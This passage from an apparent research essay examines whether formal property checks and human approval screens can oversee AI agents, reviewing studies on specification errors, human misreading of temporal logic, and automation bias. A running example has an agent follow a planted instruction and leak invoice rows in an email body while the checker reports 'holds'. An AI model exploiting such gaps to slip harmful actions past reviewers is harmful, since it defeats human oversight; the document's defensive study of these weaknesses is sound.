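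Half is probably too high a figure for an AI agent's permissions, because several of these pitfalls are specific to Lean and wouldn't arise in a simpler rule language. Other audits also found fewer flaws. Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark whose creators read their specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) built a system that proves when a coding task's description contradicts its tests. They audited the formal texts behind 60 of its machine-checked certificates and found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Of the 99 wrong verdicts they traced, 69% came from the step that links the specification to the tests, 20% came from the specification, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

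Models may already write better specifications than people, at least for short and fully described problems. In a separate test by Biyani and Dvijotham, 180 of 187 specifications from their system were provably equivalent to ones people had written. A remark like "summary totals only" gives a model much less information than a full description does.

### Translating the property back into English

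Amster and colleagues' tool, also called claimcheck, uses two model calls to look for mismatches between the formal text and the original requirement. One model describes in plain English what the formal text guarantees, without seeing the requirement. A second model compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

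In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. The formal text contained this condition, where a is the original array and c is the result:

a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

The first model described the result as all the elements except the last. The second model compared this description with the word "front" in the requirement and reported the conflict. The first model works without seeing the requirement because a model that had just read it might have misread the condition as removing the front element and overlooked the wrong index.

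The test set has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. In 362 pairs, the formal text is a program contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the other 2,872, it is a mathematical statement in Lean or one of two similar systems, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,380 pairs the formal text doesn't match the requirement, mostly because someone deliberately changed a number, loosened a condition or negated a statement. The other 1,854 pairs match, but 1,029 of them contain rewrites that don't change the meaning, so a model can't score well just by noticing edits. All 182 defective Dafny contracts still pass verification.

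claimcheck caught 94.5% of the defects in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean. It also raised false alarms on about 8% to 22% of the faithful pairs, depending on the language. Amster and colleagues compared it with a single call to the same judging model, which received both texts at once and the same advice on what to look for. If accepting a pair counts as approving it, their published rates convert to d′ as follows.

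| Language and method | Faithful pairs accepted | Defective pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single call | 85.6% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| Lean, single call | 70.5% | 4.1% | 2.3 |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 2.3 |

The blind translation helped the judge tell good specifications from bad ones in Dafny, but in Lean it mostly made the judge more likely to accept both. The average of the two success rates, which Amster and colleagues report, still rose by 4.7 percentage points in Lean. At the Lean rates, if 100 of 1,000 specifications were defective, the judge would raise about 88 correct alarms and 113 false ones, and a person would have to sort them out.

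The two steps seem to help stronger judges less. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 91% and 95% in a single call without the advice. With the advice, a single call scored within a point of a two-step version on every language. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, in which direct reading beat back-translation. The errors in those statements were probably closer to real ones than deliberate edits are. Because claimcheck takes the written requirement as given, it can't detect a requirement the user forgot to write down.

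Ye and Yin's system lets the user judge whether a formula matches what they meant. It translates each formula back into English, and the user either accepts the restatement or corrects it in ordinary language. In the window-blind example, the restatement read "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", the user objected, and the next formula was right. On 500 requirements written by experts, this loop raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the model was asked to try again without being told what was wrong. Ye and Yin caution that a user's acceptance means little if the restatement misdescribes the formula, but in their tests, judgements based on the restatements agreed with experts' judgements in 99.5% of cases.

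### Testing a property with examples

A user who can't say whether a general rule is right may still know what should happen in a particular case. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder on this idea. The user describes a program, and a model writes several candidate programs along with some possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and asks the user about the test that best divides them. The score of a test t is

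score(t) = min(passes, fails) / max(passes, fails)

With eight candidates, a test that four of them pass scores 1, and a test that only one passes scores 1/7. The user says whether the test's expected result is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that don't match the answer. For the invoices, a similar tool might have the user decide whether the agent may send a "total" that consists of a single invoice, a case that the phrase "summary totals only" left open.

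Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. According to Lahiri, the share of AI-written code that participants evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Participants also reported less mental effort. This is direct evidence that examples help people judge a model's work, though the group was small and the tasks were short. Larger tests used simulated users. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) reported gains of 22 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark after one to five questions in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. In the 2024 tests, the simulated user made no mistakes because its answers came from the correct program.

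TiCoder's scoring rule gives 0 to any test that every candidate passes or every candidate fails, so it gives no priority to tests that would expose a misreading all the candidates share. For example, if every candidate rule for the invoices covered only attachments, no question about the body of the email would come up.

Lahiri's wider programme, which he calls intent formalization, includes a check that might find this gap. It takes examples of correct behaviour, alters their outcomes, and measures how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. In one of his examples, expert reviewers had labelled a specification for finding the elements common to two lists "strong", but the check showed that an empty list always satisfied it. For the invoices, one could take an acceptable email, add raw rows to its body, and see whether it still satisfies the rule. Somebody has to think of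 that alteration, and Lahiri accepts that the altered cases need to resemble mistakes that people and models make.

### Who writes the English on the approval screen

Most reviewers will read the checked property as an English sentence, which somebody has to write. For the email that has invoice rows in its body and no attachment, the screen could show "No attachment contains invoice rows: holds" or "No invoice rows will reach the auditor: holds". The checker's result is the same in both cases. Only the first sentence is true, and it gives an attentive reviewer a reason to look at the body of the email. If the acting model writes the sentence, the reviewer is again relying on the model's prose, now presented with the authority of a formal check.

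This can happen even when the writer is honest. When Amster and colleagues let the translating model read the requirement first, the share of defects claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. An acting agent has always read the request, and in the invoice example it is also following a planted instruction.

When many actions share a rule, a person can write the sentence once, together with the rule, and a program can fill in the recipient or the amount from the actual call. A restriction that a user types for a single task needs a new sentence each time. A separate model could write it from the rule and its definitions, without access to the request or the agent's messages. Palumbo and colleagues already do something similar when they translate written policies into Datalog. They number the requirements, check that each one has a rule, and have a model describe each rule without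 access to the requirement behind it. They say their test of the finished rules measures agreement with a model's reading of the policy, not with an independent human specification.

A separate model can still repeat the original mistake. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a project that uses AI to translate research papers on economics and computation into Lean. Agents of the same kind write the Lean, translate it back and compare the two versions, and Garg warns that they may share errors. Names can also mislead a translator. An earlier version of claimcheck passed along labels that revealed how Amster and colleagues had built each pair. The rule name TotalsOnly could similarly mislead a model that received it without the definition.

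EconCSLib also has a screen where human reviewers compare the paper's statement, the Lean statement and a blind translation of the Lean side by side, and record whether they match. The project has fully formalised 20 papers, and translation errors are its most common problem, but people have rarely used the screen. Garg, who knew the subject, adds that he couldn't easily tell whether the Lean definition of one standard method had its usual meaning, though his experience doesn't show how well other people read formal text.

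An approval screen could use the same layout, with the user's words in place of the paper's statement. The best time for a careful comparison is when the user states the restriction, because one check then covers every later action. In Philipp's system, a person reviews each specification, and the system then freezes it so that the agents can't weaken it. Freezing also preserves any mistake the reviewer missed. Philipp gives the example of a program that meets its specification while secretly copying its input to an extra output. None of his automated checks would stop it, because the specification doesn't rule out such copies.

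Part of the remedy needs no model at all. An email tool takes a recipient, a subject, a body and attachments, so a program could list the fields that no rule mentions:

> You asked for "summary totals only".
> Checked and confirmed: no attachment contains invoice rows.
> Not checked: the subject and body of the email.

The last line would direct the reviewer to the leaked rows, but it would not reveal a gap in a field the rule does mention, such as an attached photograph of an invoice that HasInvoiceRow can't read.

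## How well people understand formal properties

A list of checked and unchecked fields helps reviewers only if they can work out what the checked fields guarantee. Computer scientists often say that formal specifications are easy to interpret, but they rarely test this. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, a family of languages for rules about what happens over time. None included an experiment in which people other than the authors interpreted the specifications, so Siu and colleagues ran one.

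### An experiment with capture the flag

Sixty-two adults took part, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed a small grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes stationary red opponents, along with a specification that the blue team's movements would obey. Blue won by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding Red. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the specification wins, no plan can obey it, or some plan that obeys it loses. They earned more money for correct answers.

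The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which states what quantities such as position must do during given periods. As in the window-blind example, G means "throughout" and F means "at some point". Siu and colleagues quote this formula from another team's work as a simple case:

φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)
φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

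There are two ways to satisfy it. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z reaches at least 1.69 at some point between 470 and 491, and y is below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491.

Participants also had to decide whether a specification was enough to guarantee a win, which can be hard even when the wording is simple. Suppose a specification requires Blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the same 20 steps. Blue can meet both conditions without winning, even though they sound like a description of a win. If Blue starts at home, it meets the second condition before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Someone who looks only for a winning plan that meets the specification will find one and miss this problem.

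Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Participants would have scored 33% by choosing at random among the three answers, and about 50% by answering "valid" every time, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants answered "valid" more often than "invalid", both for valid specifications and for those that allowed Blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found a single winning plan. A solver would make the same mistake if it accepted a transfer because *some* possible fee keeps it under the limit.

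A reviewer could easily read "Recipient is on the approved list: holds" and picture only an ordinary email to the auditor, overlooking other emails the rule allows. If reviewers tend to make this mistake, the rules they wrongly accept will mostly be too loose. Automated proof attempts are also worse at exposing rules that are too loose, so they may share this weakness with human review.

### Experts, English and diagrams

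Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). These participants were very confident, about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. An organisation that sends difficult approvals to a specialist might therefore get somewhat better answers, but it couldn't rely on the specialist's confidence to identify which ones need a second look. Siu and colleagues note that experts don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand, and that training in auditing might help more.

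Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as text or as a decision tree. The text version replaced the symbols with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Participants tended to prefer it, but neither the text nor the tree measurably improved their accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty, and reviewers may like an English version of a property without judging the property more accurately.

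Wording may still matter. The text kept the structure of the formula, so the experiment didn't test the kind of sentence a careful writer would put on an approval screen. Diagrams may also help with other tasks. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues found that 41 students completed comprehension tasks faster when a formal specification included diagrams than when it was only text.

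### Working through examples

One remedy is to have people try out a rule before they judge it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications, written with words such as "always" and "eventually", as valid or invalid. A control group just gave their answers. Two other groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the specification.

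| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members. With groups that small, the difference between any two is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even if the gain of four or five points is real, achieving it took nearly twice as long, and a third of the answers were still wrong.

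Unlike in the earlier experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the evidence that people lean towards answering "valid" is weaker than the evidence that their accuracy is low. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed it. People could understand a rule well enough to draw correct examples of it and still miss an example that showed it was invalid.

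One participant handled this by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for a way it could do so within the rules. It would be a good habit for a reviewer to ask, in the same way, what a hostile agent could do while every line on the screen still reads "holds", since planted instructions can turn an agent against its user.

Examples helped much more in the small test of TiCoder, where the tool chose them. Hurley and colleagues, whose participants had to find the revealing case themselves, suggest having a computer generate such edge cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that works out a temporal rule by having a person label examples and answer questions in ordinary language, but leaves a study with human users to future work.

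### Reading a rule is easier than writing one

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler language that deals with the order of events rather than measured quantities. They began the project after a speaker made a mistake explaining LTL at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. Over two years, they ran four rounds of questions. Ninety students helped generate the questions in the first round, and the later rounds measured how often people made mistakes translating from English to LTL and from LTL to English.

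| Participants | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

This is fairly encouraging for approval screens, because reviewers have to read properties, not write them. But the reading scores may overstate how well people understand the properties. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing what it means, so they also showed people sequences of lights and asked whether each one satisfied a formula.

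The word "until" caused many of the errors. In LTL, "x until y" requires that y eventually happens. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 showed signs of missing this when they translated formulas into English. Suppose an approval screen reports that the property "The folder stays locked until the backup finishes" holds. With the standard "until", the checker has established that the backup will finish. A weaker version of the operator doesn't require the backup to finish, but its English translation would probably be the same. A reviewer could therefore read a fair translation and still be wrong about what the checker established.

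Another common error concerned "always". The formula

Red => after(after(after(Red)))

says that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. It says nothing about any later moment, but several people, including researchers, read it as a rule that applies whenever the light is on. When people wrote formulas, leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in all three rounds. A rule with this mistake might check an agent's first email and ignore the rest, and a reviewer could easily read it as covering them all.

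Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences of lights. People were more accurate on this task than in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they again found it harder to recognise sequences that broke a rule than ones that obeyed it.

### Rules that contain "if"

Older research used Z, a language for specifying software with logic and set theory. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z, in four experiments of 40 people each. One experiment covered rules of the form "if p, then q". Participants saw a rule and a fact and chose what followed from them, and one of the options was "nothing". The invented rule "If a payment is over €500, a manager has approved it" illustrates the four patterns.

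| Known fact | What follows | Correct answers for this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is €800 | A manager has approved it | 98% |
| A manager has approved it | Nothing about the amount | 85% |
| No manager has approved it | The payment is not over €500 | 83% |
| The payment is €300 | Nothing about the manager | 73% |

The last row matters for approvals. If the payment is €300, the condition doesn't apply, so a checker will report that the rule holds whether or not a manager has seen the payment. People with training in logic answered questions of this kind wrong about a quarter of the time.

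Participants answered correctly more often when the rules described realistic systems (90%) than when they described colours and shapes (79%), although on many tasks in the other experiments they did better with the abstract versions. More experienced users of Z scored higher. Vinter and colleagues also found that people tended to make the same errors. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated one simple piece of Z into English in the same way. A second reviewer may therefore miss the same mistake as the first.

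Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students towards the end of a course on Z. They were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols and 83% of the time about a single "if". Accuracy fell to 66% when one "if" was inside another, and to 63% for operations whose descriptions didn't cover every situation. Of these tasks, the last is the closest to judging a property with a gap in it.

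### Checking one translated step at a time

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a tool for a university linear algebra course that keeps the formal language in the background. A student writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it, and a separate model call translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the student's proof. The student then sees each original step next to its restatement, with a green mark if Lean verified it. The method resembles claimcheck's blind back-translation, except that a person makes the comparison.

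Guo and colleagues observed 23 students, none of whom could have written a Lean proof unaided. When the tool marked a whole proof as verified but the student doubted it, the student's confidence did not rise immediately. It rose substantially as they checked that each restatement matched what they had meant. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was surprised when the tool accepted the proof. They became more confident only after going through the steps and finding a note with the details missing from the step they doubted.

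The students' judgements were mostly right, which matters more than their confidence because confidence can be misplaced. They agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful restatements and 83% of the unfaithful ones. If we count accepting a restatement as approving it, these rates give a d′ of about 2.1. This figure is rough because there were only 40 unfaithful steps and the researchers prompted students to say whether each restatement was what they meant.

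Students were less careful while they were still revising. They went first to the steps with error messages, and in three cases they overlooked a mistranslated step because the tool had marked it green. The tool also mistranslated incorrect steps more often (22 of 117) than correct ones (18 of 1,038). Often the student had made a small slip that prevented the Lean statement from compiling, and the translating model corrected it without flagging the change. An approval screen would have the same problem if a model repaired a faulty description of an action and then reported that the repaired version passed.

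The tool required students to confirm every restatement before submitting their work, but they usually waited until all the marks were green. Guo and colleagues considered asking for confirmation before showing any marks, but expected this to become tedious. Twenty of the 23 students said that reading the Lean code gave them no further information they needed, although they found it useful to know the code was there.

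These students had written the steps themselves and had studied the subject. A user who checks a restatement of their own instruction, "summary totals only", is in a similar position, but an employee who approves actions under someone else's policy would probably find mistranslations harder to spot.

### Do these results apply to short properties?

"Total at most €2,000" is much simpler than most of the specifications in these experiments. Siu and colleagues' formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, and Hurley and colleagues' 43 to 97. Neither team found that complexity significantly predicted accuracy within its range, but this is weak evidence about a property with only three or four symbols. None of these studies tested short properties like those an approval screen would show.

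The closest evidence comes from work on single "if" rules in Z, where people made the simplest inference correctly 98% of the time. A spending limit has no "if" and requires no training in logic, so I expect nearly everyone to understand what it means, apart from details such as whether the total includes fees.

A person can understand a rule's wording without knowing what the rule still allows, which the capture-the-flag participants had to work out for every specification. For example, a spending limit of €2,000 allows a non-refundable hotel booking in the wrong week, or ten payments of €200 to a stranger. Shortening a property makes it easier to read but doesn't make these possibilities easier to think of. Several short properties together can also have a gap that isn't visible in any one of them, as with the two conditions about the flag and home.

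Reviewers would probably score well on a comprehension quiz about short properties, but their scores would be a poor guide to how often they approve unsafe actions. A better test would show them the same property beside two actions that both satisfy it, one harmless and one harmful, and measure how often they approve each.

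## How reviewers respond to a machine's verdict

A reviewer who can't work out what a property still allows may treat a verdict of "holds" as enough reason to approve the action. This is automation bias, which leads to commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong output, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Either screen in the invoice example can cause either error. Someone who sends report.csv because the agent calls it "ready to send" makes a commission error. Someone who would normally open the attachment, but doesn't because the agent mentions no problem, makes an omission error. With a checker, a reviewer would make a commission error by refusing a harmless email to a supplier because the checker flagged a violation of a mistranslated rule. Even when the checker's result is correct, a reviewer who sees only "Recipient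 is on the approved list: holds" may make an omission error by letting the raw rows through.

### A checker that caused both errors

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both errors with software that checks prescriptions. They gave 120 Australian medical students nine patient cases, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. Only one medicine in each list was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the students worked without the software. In three others, the software flagged the dangerous medicine. In the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

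If prescribing a medicine counts as approving it, the results convert to d′ as follows.

| | Safe medicine approved | Dangerous medicine approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 92.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 |
| Checker right | 94.7% | 8.3% | 3.0 |
| Checker wrong | 35.7% | 77.8% | −1.1 |

The negative figure means that students with the faulty checker were more likely to prescribe the dangerous medicine than the safe one. Compared with having no checker, the missing alert reduced the number of correct decisions about dangerous medicines by about 56%, and the false alert reduced the number of correct decisions about safe medicines by about 61%. Neither interruptions nor longer cases made a significant difference.

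These students could have checked the alerts in a standard drug reference, which was available from the same screen. They had been told in the instructions that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always look the medicine up.

Still, the table doesn't show that people are better off without a checker. If a checker flagged two-thirds of dangerous prescriptions and missed the rest, students would let through about 31% of the dangerous medicines at the table's rates, compared with 49% without a checker. The checker would have missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous medicines that students let through. This estimate is rough, because the false alert in the faulty cases may have drawn attention away from the real danger, and because people might rely less on a checker once they knew it missed a third of the problems.

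Lyell and colleagues' checker displayed nothing when it found no problems. An approval screen that prints "holds" beside each property reassures reviewers more explicitly, so it could have a stronger effect, but their experiment didn't test that.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for 12 of the 40 cases were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones.

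Pathologists did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

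The radiologists' fall from 80% to 20% and the pathologists' rate of 7% differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The radiologist figures include every error on a case with a wrong suggestion, while the pathologist figure leaves out anyone who would have been wrong anyway. A rate can also look low because much of the advice was good, as in a study of military cadets.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to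 a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice, with rejections in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rejection figures are doubtful because they count every round in which the advice was right and the participant didn't switch, which appears to include people who already agreed with it. Cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of them, the 229 reported rejections came from about 258 rounds. But someone guessing between the two answers would start out right about half the time and have nothing to change. The experiment therefore shows that people often kept their first answer, but not that they distrusted good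 advice.

Few of the cadets and the public followed the advice when it was wrong, perhaps partly because both groups had committed to an answer before they saw it. They could also compare the aircraft with a guide to three visible features. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so there is little reason to expect the same rate on every approval screen.

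The term "automation" may also be too narrow, because people may be following advice in general. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, advice from a human analyst changed answers almost as often as advice from an AI. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Removing the word "AI" from a screen may therefore do little.

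### Partial shifts and expertise

Advice can also move a judgement without replacing it. This is called anchoring, and researchers often measure it with a quantity known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. A reviewer approving an action must say yes or no, so a partial shift changes the decision only if it moves the reviewer across the threshold for approval, which is most likely when the decision was already close.

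Expertise offers some protection against a machine's errors, but not reliably. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Roy and colleagues also cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers. Strong readers have less room to improve with correct prompts and more accuracy to lose when prompts are misleading.

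*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that low stakes explain much of the bias found in earlier experiments. In five of the studies it covers, online workers showed automation bias on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four more found none. Results from online workers therefore may not apply directly to an accountant approving payments. But the radiologists were experts too, so low stakes can't fully explain the bias.

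### When disagreeing takes more work

Approving an AI's action may not take the same effort as rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a difference on 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants were told the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. Half only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The others also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

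People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. After adjusting for differences between participants, Beck and colleagues found no change in accuracy. Their abstract emphasises the missed errors, but the overall pattern is mainly a shift towards accepting figures, the opposite of the shift that the amber warning caused in the earlier invented example.

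An approval screen that accepts a "yes" with one click and requires a written reason for a "no" would probably have the same effect.

Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate and caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Accuracy was measured on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it would with an agent whose requests are nearly all good. The result therefore doesn't show that sceptics make the best reviewers of AI agents.

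Participants did about equally well whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions at the bottom of the screen to find.

Nobody in this experiment worked without a suggestion, so some of those misses may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than deference to the AI. This distinction matters for approvals because telling reviewers to be more sceptical won't help them recognise that an action breaks a rule they don't understand.

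### An adviser with a mathematical proof

If people follow machines partly because machines seem reliable, a formal guarantee might increase trust. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 520 people recruited in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could choose how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest.

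Participants were randomly assigned one of four advisers. Three groups got an AI called FinBot. The first learned nothing about its quality, the second read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection organisation, had certified it, and the third read that it was "mathematically verified". The fourth group got a human adviser, Holger Müller, with a professional certificate. All four groups saw the same portfolio.

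The description of the verified FinBot promised "formal guarantees for its correct functioning" and explained that its results were computer-checked. The property behind this was meant to be that the adviser respects the customer's preferences. Tausch and colleagues illustrate it with a formula in which x is a customer's answers and f(x) is the adviser's recommendation:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

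Under the formula, a cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio, and one who wants risk may get a riskier one. The formula does not cover whether the investment will make money.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
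| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Verification did not increase trust. Average trust in the verified AI was slightly lower than in the AI with no assurance, but the differences among the three AI groups were well within what chance would produce. Ratings of how dependable the adviser seemed were also nearly identical.

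The investments are harder to interpret. Neither a comparison of averages nor one based on ranks found a significant difference among the AI groups. Individual answers varied so much that the gap of about €4,300 between the verified and unassured averages has a margin of error of roughly €7,600 either way. The paper's discussion treats the verified group's higher median as a sign that verification may be "decisive for investment behavior", the question posed in its full title. The tests don't support this, and the €15,000 gap between the medians is less meaningful than it looks. Many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different answers can move a median a long way. The verified adviser also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, though that was only about 10 people out of 133.

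Verification may have modestly increased investment, but these results can't rule out no effect. A larger experiment might detect an increase. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that the money was imaginary and that they explained verification only briefly. They plan a follow-up with real incentives and a fuller explanation.

The one clear effect was on how well people felt they understood the adviser. Participants with the verified adviser agreed more with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" than participants with the unassured one did. Tausch and colleagues describe this as a clearer mental model, but they didn't test whether participants' ideas about the adviser were correct, and a short text about proofs explains little about how an investment program works. An approval screen with the same effect could make reviewers more confident that they know what "verified"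 covers without making them better informed.

At the end, half the participants read that the investment had gained 10% a year over five imaginary years, and half read that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, although participants were told that the result was partly due to the market. One outcome that depended partly on luck changed trust far more than a proof about the adviser's behaviour did. People who supervise an agent may likewise judge it by whether its last few actions happened to go well.

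This experiment also had no bad adviser for people to reject, so even a large increase in investment wouldn't have shown that the guarantee helped them tell good advisers from bad ones.

### What people think a seal covers

Websites have displayed seals of approval since the 1990s, so there is a longer record of how people interpret a brief assurance. Tausch and colleagues review several studies of these seals. In one, from 1999, Houston and Taylor examined WebTrust, which accountants awarded to online shops for their business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products, which it didn't cover. Kirlappos and colleagues later found that users commonly relied too much on web seals and misunderstood what they assured. People can misread a browser's padlock in the same way. It indicates an encrypted connection, which a fraudulent shop can have as easily as an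 honest one.

Reviewers could easily treat "formally verified" as a general seal of approval. A reviewer who sees it beside a payment may assume that the payment is a good idea, when the checker has shown only that the amount is within the limit. Naming the property that was checked ("Total at most €2,000: holds") leaves less room for this mistake than a green badge would.

Some studies that Tausch and colleagues cite found that seals increase trust, while others found no increase. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because seals help websites that seem less trustworthy but add nothing once a site seems trustworthy enough. If that is right, giving every site the same seal would make good and bad sites look more alike. A property that holds for every action on an approval screen could similarly make suspicious requests look more respectable while changing little for ordinary ones.

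However, people can respond to information about how thoroughly an adviser has been tested. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while a comparison group of civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. The cadets knew more about AI and had studied how to work with it, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that training caused the difference.

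### Models that defer to tools

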